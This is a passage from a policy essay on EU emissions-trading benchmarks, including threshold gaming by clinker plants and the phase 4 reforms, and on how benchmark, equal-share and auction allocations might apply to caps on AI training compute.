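A formula that used only past output would have gone on giving full allocations to plants that had nearly stopped working. The EU tried to prevent this with activity thresholds, which reduced a plant's allowances for the following year if its output fell far enough:

| Output compared with the historical level | Share of free allowances the plant kept |
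|---|---|
| Above 50% | 100% |
| 25% to 50% | 50% |
| 10% to 25% | 25% |
| Below 10% | 0% |

A plant running at 51% of its old output kept all its allowances, while one at 49% lost half. The second plant could get them back by producing slightly more, so a few tonnes of output near a threshold were worth many allowances.

Branger and colleagues give the example of a clinker plant with a historical level of a million tonnes that now expects to produce 400,000. Producing another 100,000 tonnes would take it to the 50% threshold and double its allocation. At €8 per allowance, the additional free allowances are worth €2.9 million, and covering the extra emissions costs €0.64 million. That leaves about €2.3 million, or €23 for each extra tonne of clinker, so the plant could sell the extra clinker at a considerable loss and still make money overall. For comparison, a consultancy estimated in 2008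 that shipping a tonne of clinker from Alexandria to Rotterdam cost about €20.

#### What the study did

The thresholds first applied to allowances for 2013, which depended on output in 2012. Branger and colleagues used this as a natural experiment to study 246 clinker plants. They inferred each plant's output from its public emissions records because companies do not publish output by plant. This method works well for clinker because the product is uniform and its emissions per tonne change slowly.

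They then estimated what each plant would have produced in 2012 without the thresholds. Their statistical model used national cement consumption and economic output, along with the plant's size, emissions per tonne and distance from the coast. They ran it 10,000 times to see how uncertain the result was. They also divided the countries into two groups. The low-demand group contained countries whose cement consumption in 2011 and 2012 averaged less than 70% of the 2007 level, and it included Spain, Greece, Italy, Ireland and Portugal.

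#### What it found

Across the EU, plants produced an estimated 6.4 million tonnes more clinker than they would have without the thresholds (95% interval: 2.3 to 10.2 million), or about 5% of output. The extra clinker caused about 5.8 million tonnes of CO2 emissions. The increase in clinker output was 15% in the low-demand countries overall, 28% in Spain and 56% in Greece. The study found no clear change in countries where demand had held up better. Few plants in those countries were near a threshold, so this contrast is good evidence that the thresholds caused the increase.

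The distribution of output supports the same conclusion. In the low-demand countries, many plants were operating just above 25% or 50% of their historical level in 2012, whereas the model predicted no such clusters. The model estimated that 50 plants in these countries should have lost allowances, but only 20 did.

Cement executives had told researchers in interviews that companies did this deliberately, and the study shows how. Some companies moved production between plants. One in Portugal raised output at a plant from 34% to 64% of its historical level, while output at its two other plants fell from 55% to 51% and from 71% to 60%, leaving all three above the threshold. Companies also exported more. Net clinker exports from the low-demand countries rose from 1.9 to 6.2 million tonnes in a year, mainly to Latin America and Africa, although weak demand at home would have caused much of that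 increase anyway.

Companies also put more clinker into their cement, in place of cheaper and cleaner ingredients such as slag. In Spain, the clinker content of cement rose from 76% to 82%. Because the benchmark applied to clinker, a company that used less of it got no extra allowances and, near a threshold, could lose some. A benchmark for finished cement would have let companies buy their clinker elsewhere and keep the allowances. California's benchmark counts both clinker and the minerals that companies mix with it, which avoids the worst of both problems.

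The exact numbers depend on Branger and colleagues' debatable assumptions that the allocation rule did not affect the price of cement or how much of it people bought. Standard economic theory predicts that it would, but the executives said that companies had not passed the carbon price on to customers. The study also covers only one industry in one unusually bad year. With a higher carbon price, the gains from reaching a threshold would have been larger.

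### What benchmarks did to over-allocation

The same study provides an assessment of how well the new formula dealt with over-allocation. It compares four versions of the rule for the cement industry, all using benchmarks:

| Rule | Free allowances for 2013 (million) | Profit from over-allocation, compared with output-based allocation (€ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Past output, no thresholds | 144.5 | 368 |
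| Thresholds, if nobody had gamed them | 123.2 | 207 |
| Thresholds, as companies responded to them | 138.1 | 278 |
| Output-based allocation | 98.2 | 0 |

The thresholds should have reduced over-allocation profits by 44%, but gaming cut the reduction to 24%. They removed only 4% of the allowances that plants would otherwise have received, while output-based allocation would have removed 32%.

These figures also show that a strict benchmark can't prevent over-allocation if it is multiplied by outdated output data. The EU multiplied the benchmark of 0.766 allowances per tonne of clinker by production from before the crisis. As a result, the industry received about 1.03 free allowances for each tonne it made in 2012, more than the roughly 0.9 tonnes of CO2 emitted in making each extra tonne. Output-based allocation would have given it about 0.77 per tonne.

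AI developers' output is growing, so allocations based on an old activity level would give them too little instead of too much. The fastest-growing companies would have the largest shortfall.

### Phase 4 follows recent output

The EU kept the basic formula for phase 4 but replaced the large steps with smaller ones. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2019/1842*, the authorities compare a plant's average output over the past two years with its historical activity level. If the difference is more than 15% in either direction, they change the plant's free allowances by the same percentage from the following year. After that, they make a new adjustment only when the difference moves into another five-point band, such as 20% to 25%. If the difference falls back to 15% or less, the plant returns to its original allocation.

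For a plant with a historical level of a million tonnes, this could happen over several years:

| Two-year average output (tonnes) | Difference from historical level | Free allowances, compared with the original |
|---|---|---|
| 900,000 | −10% | 100% |
| 840,000 | −16% | 84% |
| 810,000 | −19% | 84% (still in the same band) |
| 780,000 | −22% | 78% |
| 870,000 | −13% | 100% |

One stated purpose of the new arrangements was to prevent manipulation, and they remove most of the gain in the clinker example. If a plant operating at 40% of its historical level makes an extra 100,000 tonnes in one year, its two-year average is 50,000 tonnes higher in each of two successive years. Using the 2013 benchmark and correction factor, the plant receives about 72,000 more free allowances over the two years but needs 80,000 to cover the additional emissions. Under the phase 3 thresholds, it would have received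 361,000 more for the same extra output.

But the 15% trigger is still a threshold. A plant that would otherwise run steadily at 84% of its historical level can raise its output to 86% and get its full allocation back. With the same numbers, it would need 16,000 more allowances a year to cover the extra emissions, but would receive more than 115,000 extra. An expanding plant has a similar reason to go from 114% to 116%. The jump is less than a third the size of the old one at 50%, but plants are much more likely to be near it, since changes of 15% are common in ordinary business. Adjusting allocations continuously would remove the jump but require more paperwork.

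The historical level is also no longer fixed for the whole phase. It is based on output in 2014–2018 for the first five years and on output in 2019–2023 for the second five. Companies that expect another reset know that their current output may count toward their next baseline.

#### How the benchmarks tighten

The Commission also lowers the benchmarks as the best plants improve. It sets new values every five years, using a yearly rate of reduction. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1412* (2026), which contains the values for 2026–2030, explains the calculation. For clinker it goes as follows:

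1. The original benchmark was 0.766. The most efficient 10% of plants averaged 0.689 in 2021 and 2022, which is 10.1% lower.
2. Spread over the fourteen years since 2007–2008, this is a reduction of about 0.72% a year.
3. The Commission extends that rate to twenty years, which gives 14.4%.
4. The new benchmark is 0.766 × (1 − 0.144) = 0.656.

The clinker benchmark is thus 5% below what the best plants had achieved when the Commission collected the data. Those plants have to keep improving at the old rate just to stay level with it. Our clean plant, still making a million tonnes and emitting 0.75 tonnes of CO2 for each, would now get at most 656,000 free allowances and have to buy at least 94,000. The dirty one would have to buy at least 294,000.

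The law limits the total reduction over the twenty years to between 6% and 50%, and this produces some odd results:

| Product | Benchmark, 2013–2020 | Average of the best 10%, 2021–2022 | Benchmark, 2026–2030 | Total reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey cement clinker | 0.766 | 0.689 | 0.656 | 14% |
| Liquid iron (hot metal) | 1.328 | 1.360 | 1.248 | 6% |
| Float glass | 0.453 | 0.412 | 0.394 | 13% |
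| Newsprint | 0.298 | 0.018 | 0.149 | 50% |
| Nitric acid | 0.302 | 0.015 | 0.151 | 50% |

*Benchmarks are in allowances per tonne of product, and averages in tonnes of CO2 equivalent per tonne.*

Even the best liquid iron plants emit more than the original benchmark, but the benchmark must still fall by a minimum amount. The best nitric acid plants have almost eliminated their emissions, yet they receive ten times as many free allowances as they need because the benchmark cannot fall by more than half. Updating benchmarks as an industry improves can therefore still give firms too many allowances when technology improves faster than the law allows benchmarks to fall. Algorithms for training AI have improved much faster than furnaces, so similar limits on a compute benchmark could cause much larger errors.

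Updating the benchmarks also reintroduces a weak form of the old incentive to pollute. A plant that becomes cleaner helps lower the next benchmark, which reduces its own future allocation. One plant among hundreds has little influence on the average of the best 10%, but in an industry with ten plants, the best 10% is a single plant, and its owner largely determines the benchmark for everyone.

Redefining which emissions count can raise a benchmark by more than years of tightening have lowered it. The benchmark for soda ash, a chemical used in making glass, rose from 0.843 to 1.122 because the EU changed which emissions producers must report. The best soda ash plants had become cleaner under the old definition.

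### The reforms of 2025 and 2026

Several recent changes try to stop the system from penalizing efficiency. The most instructive one concerns plants that receive allowances for the heat or fuel they use. If such a plant makes the same products with 20% less heat, its recorded activity falls by 20%, and it could lose a fifth of its free allowances although its output has not changed. The 2019 rules let operators avoid the cut by proving that they had become more efficient. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/772* (2025) instead introduced a standard calculation, which applies to allowances from 2026:

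expected activity = the sum, over all products, of (past heat use per tonne × current output) + other heat use

Here, "other heat use" includes heat sold to others and new products. If a plant once used 100 units of heat to make 50,000 tonnes and now needs only 80 for the same output, its expected activity is still 100 units and it keeps its allowances. A plant gains nothing by wasting heat. The formula corrects the same fault that makes an own-baseline cap on compute penalize efficient developers.

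The 2025 regulation also stops free allowances on the day a production line closes, instead of at the end of the year, and raises the minimum adjustment to an allocation from 100 allowances to 300. Under other recent rules, companies that must carry out energy audits can lose 20% of their free allocation if they don't act on the recommendations. Plants whose emissions per tonne are in the highest fifth for their product get their full allocation only if they have a plan to become climate-neutral and meet its targets.

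The EU has also widened some product definitions so that companies can change technology without losing their benchmark. Alternatives to cement clinker now come under the clinker benchmarks. Steel made by direct reduction, which can be much cleaner than using a blast furnace, comes under the benchmark for liquid iron. The Commission excluded direct-reduction plants when it calculated the new value for liquid iron, so the first companies to switch did not lower the benchmark for the rest.

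The tighter benchmark values for 2026–2030 took effect in June 2026. According to Refindustry's *EU updates ETS free-allocation benchmarks for 2026-2030* (2026), free allowances should fall by more than 16% on average in 2026, and the benchmarks for heat and fuel each fell by 34%. Argus' *EU consults on ETS benchmark values for 2026-30* (2026) reports a Commission estimate that free allowances would still cover about 75% of industry's emissions on average. It also reports that the decision to keep counting electricity emissions in about 14 product benchmarks, which made some of them higher than expected, would cost about €4 billion over the five years.

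In its June regulation, the Commission responded to industry complaints by promising to propose more free allowances for plants that use the heat and fuel benchmarks. It made the proposal on July 17, three weeks after adopting the new values (European Parliament, 2026). Companies can therefore get more free allowances by persuading lawmakers to change the benchmark, as well as by producing more. Under a common benchmark, though, a company that lobbies successfully wins the same higher rate for all its competitors.

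Free allocation is eventually supposed to end for many products. The EU has adopted a carbon border adjustment mechanism, which charges importers for the emissions from making their goods. The European Parliament's research service describes it as a replacement for free allocation (EPRS, 2026). The mechanism is still being phased in and does not cover every industry at risk of carbon leakage.

### From rewarding emissions to rewarding output

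Under grandfathering, the dirtier of the two clinker plants received more free allowances because it had emitted more. With benchmarks, both plants receive the same number for the same output. If the dirtier plant cuts its emissions by 0.1 tonnes per tonne of clinker, it needs 100,000 fewer allowances a year and keeps all its free ones, at least until the Commission next updates the benchmark.

But expanding has become cheaper as free allowances have come to follow recent output. In phase 3, the clean plant needed 0.75 allowances for each extra tonne of clinker and received no extra free allowances. If it now expands by enough to trigger an adjustment, it can receive up to 0.656 free allowances for each extra tonne, leaving 0.094 to buy. That removes 87% of the carbon cost of growing for the clean plant, and 69% for the dirty one. This subsidy makes sense for the EU, which wants cement and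 steel production to stay in Europe while emissions per tonne fall, but it is harder to justify when the aim is to slow an industry's growth.

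## Building a benchmark for AI compute

Under a benchmark, a firm gets more allowances the more it produces, so the regulator has to choose an output it is happy to see grow. The EU could reward tonnes of cement and steel because it objected only to the emissions from making them. The choice is less obvious for training compute, which developers use to make more capable models. A regulator that wants to save electricity can reward capability as the EU rewarded steel output. A regulator that wants to slow the arrival of dangerous capabilities can't, because the extra allowances would encourage developers to produce them.

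The most developed benchmark proposal for AI, Bornstein and Bedi's *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026), aims to reduce the industry's energy use and help small companies and academics compete. It covers inference, the use of a finished model to answer customers, but not training, because Bornstein and Bedi fear that a cap on all development compute would be unrealistic and harm research. By contrast, according to *Beyond Training* (2026), every compute threshold in current law attaches its duties to training and none to inference.

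### How AI Cap-and-Trade works

Each year a governing body gives free allowances to every company whose FLOP exceed a set number. The allowances are in units of power, such as one megawatt, and a company can use them for inference, sell them or save them for later years. It receives:

allowances = output × benchmark × assistance factor

Output is the number of FLOP the company uses, and Bornstein and Bedi point to the EU's two-year average as a way to measure it. The benchmark is a standard amount of power per FLOP. The assistance factor is normally 1, but the regulator could raise it for a company that runs on hydropower or lower it for one that broke the rules or abused a monopoly.

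Their own figures allow a rough example. They put OpenAI at 2.5 billion prompts a day and about 8e14 FLOP per prompt, which comes to 7.3e26 FLOP a year. At 0.34 watt-hours per prompt, the higher of two figures they cite, each operation takes about 1.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule). If the regulator made that the benchmark, a company with this output would receive 35 one-megawatt allowances, whatever its own efficiency:

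| Company's energy per FLOP | Power it needs | Allowances it receives | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 picojoules | 28 MW | 35 | Sells 7 |
| 1.5 picojoules | 35 MW | 35 | Breaks even |
| 1.9 picojoules | 44 MW | 35 | Buys 9 |

Bornstein and Bedi hope that small, efficient companies will support themselves partly by selling allowances while they establish themselves. They would give the allowances away for free to prevent "AI leakage", their term for an AI version of carbon leakage.

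### The two theorems

To show that the system reduces computing, Bornstein and Bedi model a company that weighs better performance against the cost of getting it. If the company uses x FLOP a year, its utility is:

u(x) = −x^(−k) − a·x

The first term stands for the model's error, which shrinks as x grows, at a rate that depends on k. The second is the running cost, at a per FLOP. The company keeps adding FLOP until the next one costs as much as it gains, which gives Theorem 1:

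x* = (k / a)^(1/(k+1))

With trading, the company also chooses y, the number of FLOP whose allowances it sells at price b. If y is negative, it buys. It now maximizes:

u(x, y) = −x^(−k) − a·x + b·y, subject to x + y ≤ F

F is the number of FLOP its allowances cover, which equals the allowances divided by its own power per FLOP. The company sells whatever it does not use, so y = F − x. Every FLOP it performs therefore costs it a to run and also b, the price it could have got for the allowance. This gives Theorem 2:

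x* = (k / (a + b))^(1/(k+1)) and y* = F − x*

Because a + b is larger than a, the company uses fewer FLOP than before, whether it buys or sells allowances. With k = 1 and a = b = 0.01, its use falls by 29%, from 10 units to 7.1. If its allowances cover 10 units, it sells the other 2.9 and is better off than without the system.

The algebra is correct, but it takes the price b as given. If the regulator gave every such company enough for 10 units, all of them would want to sell and none would want to buy, so the price would fall to zero. The reduction depends on the regulator handing out less than companies would otherwise use.

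### What changes when allowances follow use

A bigger problem is that Theorem 2 treats F as fixed, but in the allocation formula the output is the company's own FLOP, so F grows when the company computes more. Bornstein and Bedi do not analyze this case, but their model extends to it in a few lines.

Let B be the benchmark, E the company's own power per FLOP, and the assistance factor 1. If allowances follow current use, then F = x × B/E. Putting this into the utility function, with y = F − x as before, gives:

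u(x) = −x^(−k) − (a + b − b·B/E)·x

Each FLOP still uses up an allowance worth b, but it now also earns the company new allowances worth b × B/E. The best choice becomes:

x* = (k / (a + b(1 − B/E)))^(1/(k+1))

For a company exactly at the benchmark, E = B, the two amounts cancel. The formula turns back into Theorem 1, and the promised reduction disappears. A company that is more efficient than the benchmark computes more than it would have with no system at all. With the same numbers as before:

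| Rule | Company's power per FLOP | FLOP it uses (units) |
|---|---|---|
| No trading system | Any | 10.0 |
| Fixed allocation | Any | 7.1 |
| Allocation follows use | 25% above benchmark | 9.1 |
| Allocation follows use | At benchmark | 10.0 |
| Allocation follows use | 20% below benchmark | 11.5 |
| Allocation follows use | Half the benchmark | No limit |

In the last row, the new allowances cover the full cost of computing, so the company gains by running any computation, even a useless one, until all its chips are in use.

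A delay between use and allocation helps a little. With a two-year average, an extra FLOP this year adds half a FLOP to the average in each of the next two years. If the company discounts the future at 10% a year, it values those later allowances at 87% of immediate ones. It would then use 9.4 units at the benchmark, a 6% reduction instead of 29%.

Bornstein and Bedi also expect the benchmark to fall as companies become more efficient, and the total number of FLOP to fall with it. But the total would not necessarily fall. If B and E both drop by a fifth, B/E stays the same and the incentive to compute does not change. Companies would also use less power for each operation, which makes operations cheaper.

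### A subsidy on output

Environmental economists worked out this effect long before anyone proposed it for AI. Fischer (2001), in *Rebating Environmental Policy Revenues*, showed that giving firms permits in proportion to output combines a price on emissions with a subsidy on production. For each unit it makes, a firm pays a net charge of:

γ × (μ − ē)

Here γ is the permit price, μ is the firm's emissions per unit of output, and ē is the number of permits it receives per unit of output. A firm whose emissions match its allocation pays nothing for producing more, like the AI company at the benchmark.

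But the firm keeps its full incentive to make each unit more cleanly, as clinker plants do under the EU's benchmark. AI Cap-and-Trade could therefore lower the power needed per FLOP, which is one of its purposes. It would not limit how many FLOP companies perform, or even how much power they use in total, since every extra FLOP creates more allowances.

Fischer calls a system of this kind a tradable performance standard, and describes how one went wrong. In 1982 the U.S. Environmental Protection Agency set an average for the lead in leaded gasoline and let refineries below the average sell credits to those above it. Producers then had a reason to add a little lead to unleaded gasoline, so that it would count as leaded and earn credits. Others diluted leaded gasoline with alcohol. By the end of 1985, about 600 alcohol blenders had joined a program that the agency had designed for fewer than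 200 refineries. Under a similar standard for AI, an efficient data center could earn credits by generating answers that no user requested.

A regulator can stop the total from growing by scaling all allocations down to fit a fixed pool, as the EU does. But the subsidy remains, and firms that want to produce more bid up the price of permits. Fischer and Fox derive this price increase formally in *On the Scope for Output-Based Rebating in Climate Policy*.

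A large market share can also weaken a developer's incentive to become more efficient. *Market Power and Output-Based Refunding of Environmental Policy Revenues* (Fischer, 2003) found that when firms get their emissions payments back in proportion to output, a firm with share s of the market keeps only 1 − s of the usual incentive to become cleaner. In the three-developer example, A did 83% of last year's training. Suppose it does the same share of inference, all three are equally efficient, and the regulator sets the benchmark at the industry average. If A then cuts its power per FLOP by 10%, the benchmark falls by 8.3%, and A keeps only 17% of the benefit. The regulator can avoid this by fixing the benchmark in advance.

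#### When a subsidy is justified

*Allocation of Emissions Permits in a Federal Cap-and-Trade Program* summarizes earlier research finding that allocating permits by recent output, which subsidizes production, generally makes a permit market less efficient but can help when the economy has other distortions. Fischer and Fox study two of these distortions, leakage to unregulated competitors and taxes on labor. In their simulations of the U.S. economy, output-based allocation for energy-intensive industries that face foreign competition could do better than auctioning the permits and using the revenue to cut taxes.

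Unlike the argument from AI leakage, their theory also limits the size of the subsidy. Leaving taxes aside, the subsidy should not exceed the harm it prevents elsewhere. If foreign developers add three FLOP for every ten that domestic developers give up, and all these FLOP are equally dangerous, a rebate of 30% of the charge is justified. A full rebate would be justified only if foreign developers replaced every FLOP given up.

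#### Using the formula for a compute cap

If a regulator uses the formula to cap compute instead of power, allowances and output are both measured in FLOP, so the benchmark is one FLOP per FLOP. Each developer then receives its own past use times an assistance factor, which is equivalent to an own-baseline cap.

Even the original version is much like rewarding emissions, because it rewards FLOP, and power use rises almost in step with FLOP. *Economic Implications of Alternative Allocation Schemes for Emission Allowances* (Böhringer and Lange, 2005) compared emissions-based with output-based allocation as ways to protect production and jobs in energy-intensive industries. The emissions-based rule cost more, and the difference grew as the international price of allowances rose.

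### Other outputs a regulator could reward

A benchmark for training compute needs some output other than FLOP. It must be measurable by the regulator, hard for companies to inflate, and able to grow without defeating the purpose of the cap.

#### Tokens sold

Tokens are the easiest candidate to measure because companies already count them for billing, but the count is also very easy to inflate. Roytburg (2026), in *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’*, describes how Amazon employees ran the company's AI tool on trivial tasks to climb a leaderboard of token use, although Amazon had told them that their rank would not affect performance reviews. On a similar leaderboard at Meta, usage passed 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, or about 24 million per day for each of the roughly 85,000 workers it covered. Fortune (2026) reported that the companies soon scrapped the tracking. Companies would probably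 inflate their own counts too if allowances worth millions of dollars depended on them.

Sellers can inflate the count too. The same text can be split into tokens in several ways, and *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that writes "Damascus" as two tokens while the provider bills for four. The paper proves that only a price based on the number of characters removes the incentive to misreport. A regulator could also count characters instead of tokens, but a company could still raise that count by making its answers longer. *The More It Says, the More You Pay* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) audited 15 commercial services and flagged seven for behavior consistent with deliberate padding.

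#### Customers served

Customers are a better choice than tokens because people have some reason not to sign up for a service they do not want. Several pacing proposals also treat service to customers as a good use of compute. The think tank IFP, for example, would move resources from dangerous kinds of automated AI research to wider use of existing AI or to work that makes further automation safer.

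Suppose the regulator allows a pool of 2.42e27 FLOP of training compute, twice what A, B and C used last year, and divides it by customers. The customer numbers here are invented. With 500 million customers in all, the benchmark is 4.84e18 FLOP each:

| Developer | Training compute last year (FLOP) | Customers | Allowances by past compute | Allowances by customers | Equal allowances |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
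| A | 1e27 | 200 million | 2e27 | 9.7e26 | 8.1e26 |
| B | 2e26 | 250 million | 4e26 | 1.2e27 | 8.1e26 |
| C | 1e25 | 50 million | 2e25 | 2.4e26 | 8.1e26 |

This rule does not protect A's lead in compute. B, which has more customers, receives allowances for six times the compute it used last year, while A has to buy allowances just to repeat its last run. But the rule gives a new advantage to the developer with the most customers, and it gives no allowances to a developer that has not launched a product.

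It also encourages firms to inflate their user counts. At the rental price used earlier, $2 an hour for an H100, 4.84e18 FLOP cost about $9. If allowances were worth as much as the compute they permit, C could gain nearly $9 a year from every free account it gave away. With 50 million new accounts that nobody uses, C would double its allowances and increase the industry's total by a tenth. If the regulator held the total constant, C would still gain 82%, and A and B would each lose 9%. Counting only paying customers would help less than it seems, because C could charge just a dollar for each account.

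Companies would also argue about definitions. Fischer expects high-emission producers to ask for a narrow product category of their own, and clean producers to ask for a broad one that includes dirtier rivals. Similarly, a developer of coding agents would probably ask for a separate, more generous benchmark than the one for chatbots.

A more fundamental difficulty is that a developer needs no additional training compute to serve another customer, whereas making another tonne of clinker releases more carbon dioxide. The benchmark of 4.84e18 FLOP per customer is only the pool divided by the number of customers and does not describe efficient production. Under this rule, a developer that gains customers may train larger models.

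Counting customers could also draw compute away from safety, because a developer that moved compute from customers to safety research would lose allowances. In Gan's main scenario, such a shift, made mostly early on, lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, while customers lose services worth 11.5% of what they would have received during the period of rapid progress. These figures come from assumed risks and are not forecasts.

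#### Verified safety work

Safety research is the output a cautious regulator would most like to encourage, but it is also the hardest to verify. If the regulator counts compute, developers have a reason to label as much work as they can as safety research and to run larger experiments than they need. If it counts papers, developers will write shorter ones to raise their count. Publication makes relabeling less attractive, as the AI Futures Project argues, but developers could still publish trivial results.

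The AI Futures Project would also let companies meet a safety minimum by donating compute to outside nonprofits. Donations are easier to check because the recipient can confirm what it received and used. A company could still set up a friendly nonprofit to receive the compute, and the history of leaded gasoline suggests that small organizations would form to collect the reward.

Even honest safety work fits badly into a benchmark. If each FLOP of safety research entitled a developer to four FLOP of training, tripling its safety research would triple its permitted training. That might be worthwhile, but nobody knows how much safety research would justify each additional FLOP of training. It makes more sense to require a fixed amount of safety work before a developer receives any allowances. A developer then gains nothing by reporting more safety work than required, and the regulator does not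 have to decide how many FLOP of training that work should earn.

#### Capability per FLOP

Rewarding the developers that get the most capability from each FLOP is closest in spirit to the EU's benchmarks, and would be reasonable if the cap were on energy use. Bornstein and Bedi admire DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that responded to US limits on chip exports with more efficient methods and, in their account, matched frontier models at a fraction of the cost. They call this growth by efficiency and want incentives that produce more of it.

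A benchmark that raises allowances in proportion to efficiency is the worst candidate for a growth cap, because it gives the most compute to the developers best able to turn that compute into dangerous capabilities. A developer that found a way to get the same performance from half the compute would receive twice the allowances and get twice as much out of each, so its effective compute would rise fourfold.

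The ratio is also hard to define because capability indexes have no natural zero. A score of 150 does not mean 20% more capability than a score of 125, and adding 100 points to every score would change each developer's share. Developers could also raise their scores by training on the tests, or understate their compute by distilling a rival's model.

A regulator could reverse the rule and give efficient developers fewer FLOP, which would at least hold effective compute steady. Developers would then want to look inefficient and might make their models underperform on purpose, as they might under a perplexity limit. Even if auditors caught this, the rule would still penalize good engineering.

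### When equal entitlements are the better analogy

Under all the benchmarks considered so far, developers that produce more of some output get larger entitlements. If the regulator cannot name an output it wants to see grow, it has no reason to favor those developers. It can give each qualified developer the same entitlement, as shown in the last column of the table.

Bornstein and Bedi reject equal shares. They consider it unfair to give OpenAI, with its hundreds of millions of users, the same number of allowances as Harvey AI, a much smaller company, and they expect that leading companies would have to turn users away. They are right about inference, because each additional answer takes more compute. But the objection doesn't apply to training. Either company may want a larger model, but OpenAI doesn't need a larger one than Harvey AI just because it has more users.

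Research on permit allocation gives some support to equal entitlements. *On the Design of Optimal Grandfathering Schemes for Emission Allowances* (Lange and Böhringer, 2003) found that in a closed trading system, where the firms' own demand determines the price, the best rule gives each firm an amount proportional to its earlier emissions, plus an amount that no decision by the firm can change. The rule does not depend on past output. An equal entitlement consists only of the second amount. For AI compute, the first amount would encourage firms to inflate their baselines, because no cap limits total training before the system starts.

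Equal entitlements work best when the cap applies to individual training runs. In that case they are the same as the common limit discussed earlier, and nobody can profit by reselling a run permit because permits are not scarce.

An entitlement in a pool is worth money, so the definition of a qualified developer matters a great deal. C's equal share, 8.1e26 FLOP, would cost about $1.5 billion to use at the same rental price. Even if allowances sold for half as much as the compute they permit, C could sell its share for about $750 million. If a single run of 1e25 FLOP were enough to qualify, a company could do so for less than $20 million. Firms do adjust to such thresholds. Fischer reports that after Sweden imposed a nitrogen oxide charge on boilers producing at least 50 gigawatt-hours a year, several plants kept the annual output of their boilers at 48 or 49 gigawatt-hours.

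Qualification should therefore depend on things that take substantial effort and that the regulator wants anyway, such as secure data centers, outside testing of models and a record of safety work. Companies under common ownership should share one entitlement. Otherwise, A could split itself into five companies and claim five entitlements. The regulator should decide who qualifies, because A, B and C would all have a reason to reject a newcomer. Adding a fourth developer to the pool would reduce each share from 8.1e26 to 6.1e26 FLOP.

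## Auctioning a pool of compute allowances

A regulator that hands out equal shares still gives away something valuable and has to argue about who qualifies for it. It could sell the allowances instead. *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (Christoph, 2026) proposes an overall cap on compute for high-stakes training runs, with permits that developers can trade. Plan A, a scenario of how governments could handle AI well by the team behind the forecast AI 2027, goes further. Countries cap their production of computing power and robots and auction the permits. The team puts the chance of something like Plan A happening at 5–20%, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026).

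A regulator could run the system each year as follows:

1. It sets the pool, which is again 2.42e27 FLOP for A, B and C.
2. It divides the pool into blocks, here 242 blocks of 1e25 FLOP, and qualified developers submit sealed bids.
3. Before each training run, the developer deposits allowances for the compute it plans to use. When the run ends, it surrenders allowances for what it actually used. Experiments count too.
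4. Developers with too few or too many allowances trade them, within limits that the regulator sets.
5. Auditors compare each developer's compute with its allowances, and the regulator penalizes shortfalls.

In the EU's carbon market, a company without enough allowances to cover its emissions pays €100 for each excess tonne, adjusted for inflation, and still owes the missing allowances. Christoph suggests random audits and escalating penalties, so that complying costs less than cheating. But a fine alone would let a rich developer break the cap and keep the model, so the regulator should also be able to forbid the developer from using or releasing it.

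### A worked auction

Suppose the developers make the hypothetical bids below. Each bid is the most a developer would pay for permission to use one block, on top of the roughly $18.5 million that the computing costs at the rental price used earlier.

| Developer | Highest bids | Next bids | Lowest bids |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 blocks at $30 million | 100 at $15 million | 42 at $5 million |
| B | 60 blocks at $25 million | 60 at $12 million | none |
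| C | 20 blocks at $20 million | 20 at $8 million | none |

The regulator accepts the highest bids until it has sold all 242 blocks. A gets 162, B gets 60 and C gets 20. In a uniform-price auction, every winner pays the same price per block, here the highest losing bid. That is $15 million, which A bid per block for another 38 blocks it did not get. The auction raises $3.63 billion.

Grandfathering would have given A 83% of the pool, B 17% and C less than 1%. The auction gives them 67%, 25% and 8%. C does better because its bids reflect how much compute it wants for training now, which is much more than twice what its last run used.

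The regulator could instead charge each winner its own bid. Developers would then try to guess the lowest winning price and bid just above it. A company that knows the market well would guess better than a newcomer, so a uniform price suits C.

As with any pool, the rule still needs a separate limit on each run, or A could buy every block and use them all for one model.

### Why the pool must not depend on past use

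An auction gives developers no allowances for their past training. A company that trained an oversized model last year pays the same price for an allowance as one that trained nothing.

Firms are again rewarded for past use if the regulator sets every pool at twice the previous year's total. Suppose A does an extra run of 1e27 FLOP before the auction, at a cost of $1.85 billion. The pool grows by 200 blocks to 442, which is enough to satisfy every bid in the table, so the price falls to the regulator's minimum, say $5 million. A can now buy all the blocks it wants, and the difference between what they are worth to it and what it pays rises from $1.5 billion to $3.5 billion. This $2 billion gain exceeds the cost of the extra run, even if A never uses the model.

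Such a rule also rewards firms for buying allowances and not using them. If A leaves 60 blocks unused, the next pool is 120 blocks smaller, and B and C have less to bid for. The regulator can avoid both problems by measuring the total once, as of an early date, and then setting the pool for each year in advance at 2.42e27 FLOP in the first year, 4.84e27 in the second, and so on.

Christoph's permits would also weaken the limit set by a fixed pool. He wants independent evaluators to assign each developer a risk multiplier, so that developers with better safeguards need fewer permits for the same compute. This gives developers a financial reason to invest in safety. But if all three developers earned a multiplier of 0.8, a pool of 2.42e27 FLOP would permit about 3e27. Multipliers of 1 or more would keep the incentive without raising the total.

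### Does it matter who gets the allowances first?

In a well-functioning market, the initial allocation doesn't affect who ends up using the allowances. Montgomery (1972), in *Markets in licenses and efficient pollution control programs*, proved this for pollution permits. Hahn and Stavins (2010), in *The Effect of Allowance Allocations on Cap-and-Trade System Performance*, call this result the independence property.

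Suppose the regulator instead grandfathers the 242 blocks, giving A 200, B 40 and C 2, and then allows trade. B would pay up to $25 million each for another 20 blocks, and C would pay up to $20 million each for another 18. A values its last blocks at $15 million each. If the market price settles at $15 million, A sells 38 blocks, leaving A with 162, B with 60 and C with 20, the same allocation the auction produced.

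The difference between auctioning and grandfathering is who gets the money. Firm A pays $2.43 billion in the auction. Under grandfathering it pays nothing and receives $570 million from its rivals, which leaves it $3 billion better off. Grandfathering also leaves Firm B $600 million better off, but Firm C only $30 million.

Hahn and Stavins explain that this property makes permit systems attractive to politicians, who can hand out allowances to win votes without raising the total cost of the policy. In 1990, American legislators won Senator John Glenn's support for the Clean Air Act amendments by giving bonus allowances to Ohio power companies that burned high-sulfur coal. A compute regulator might buy A's support the same way, but in this example it would cost $3 billion a year.

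#### Windfall profits in Europe

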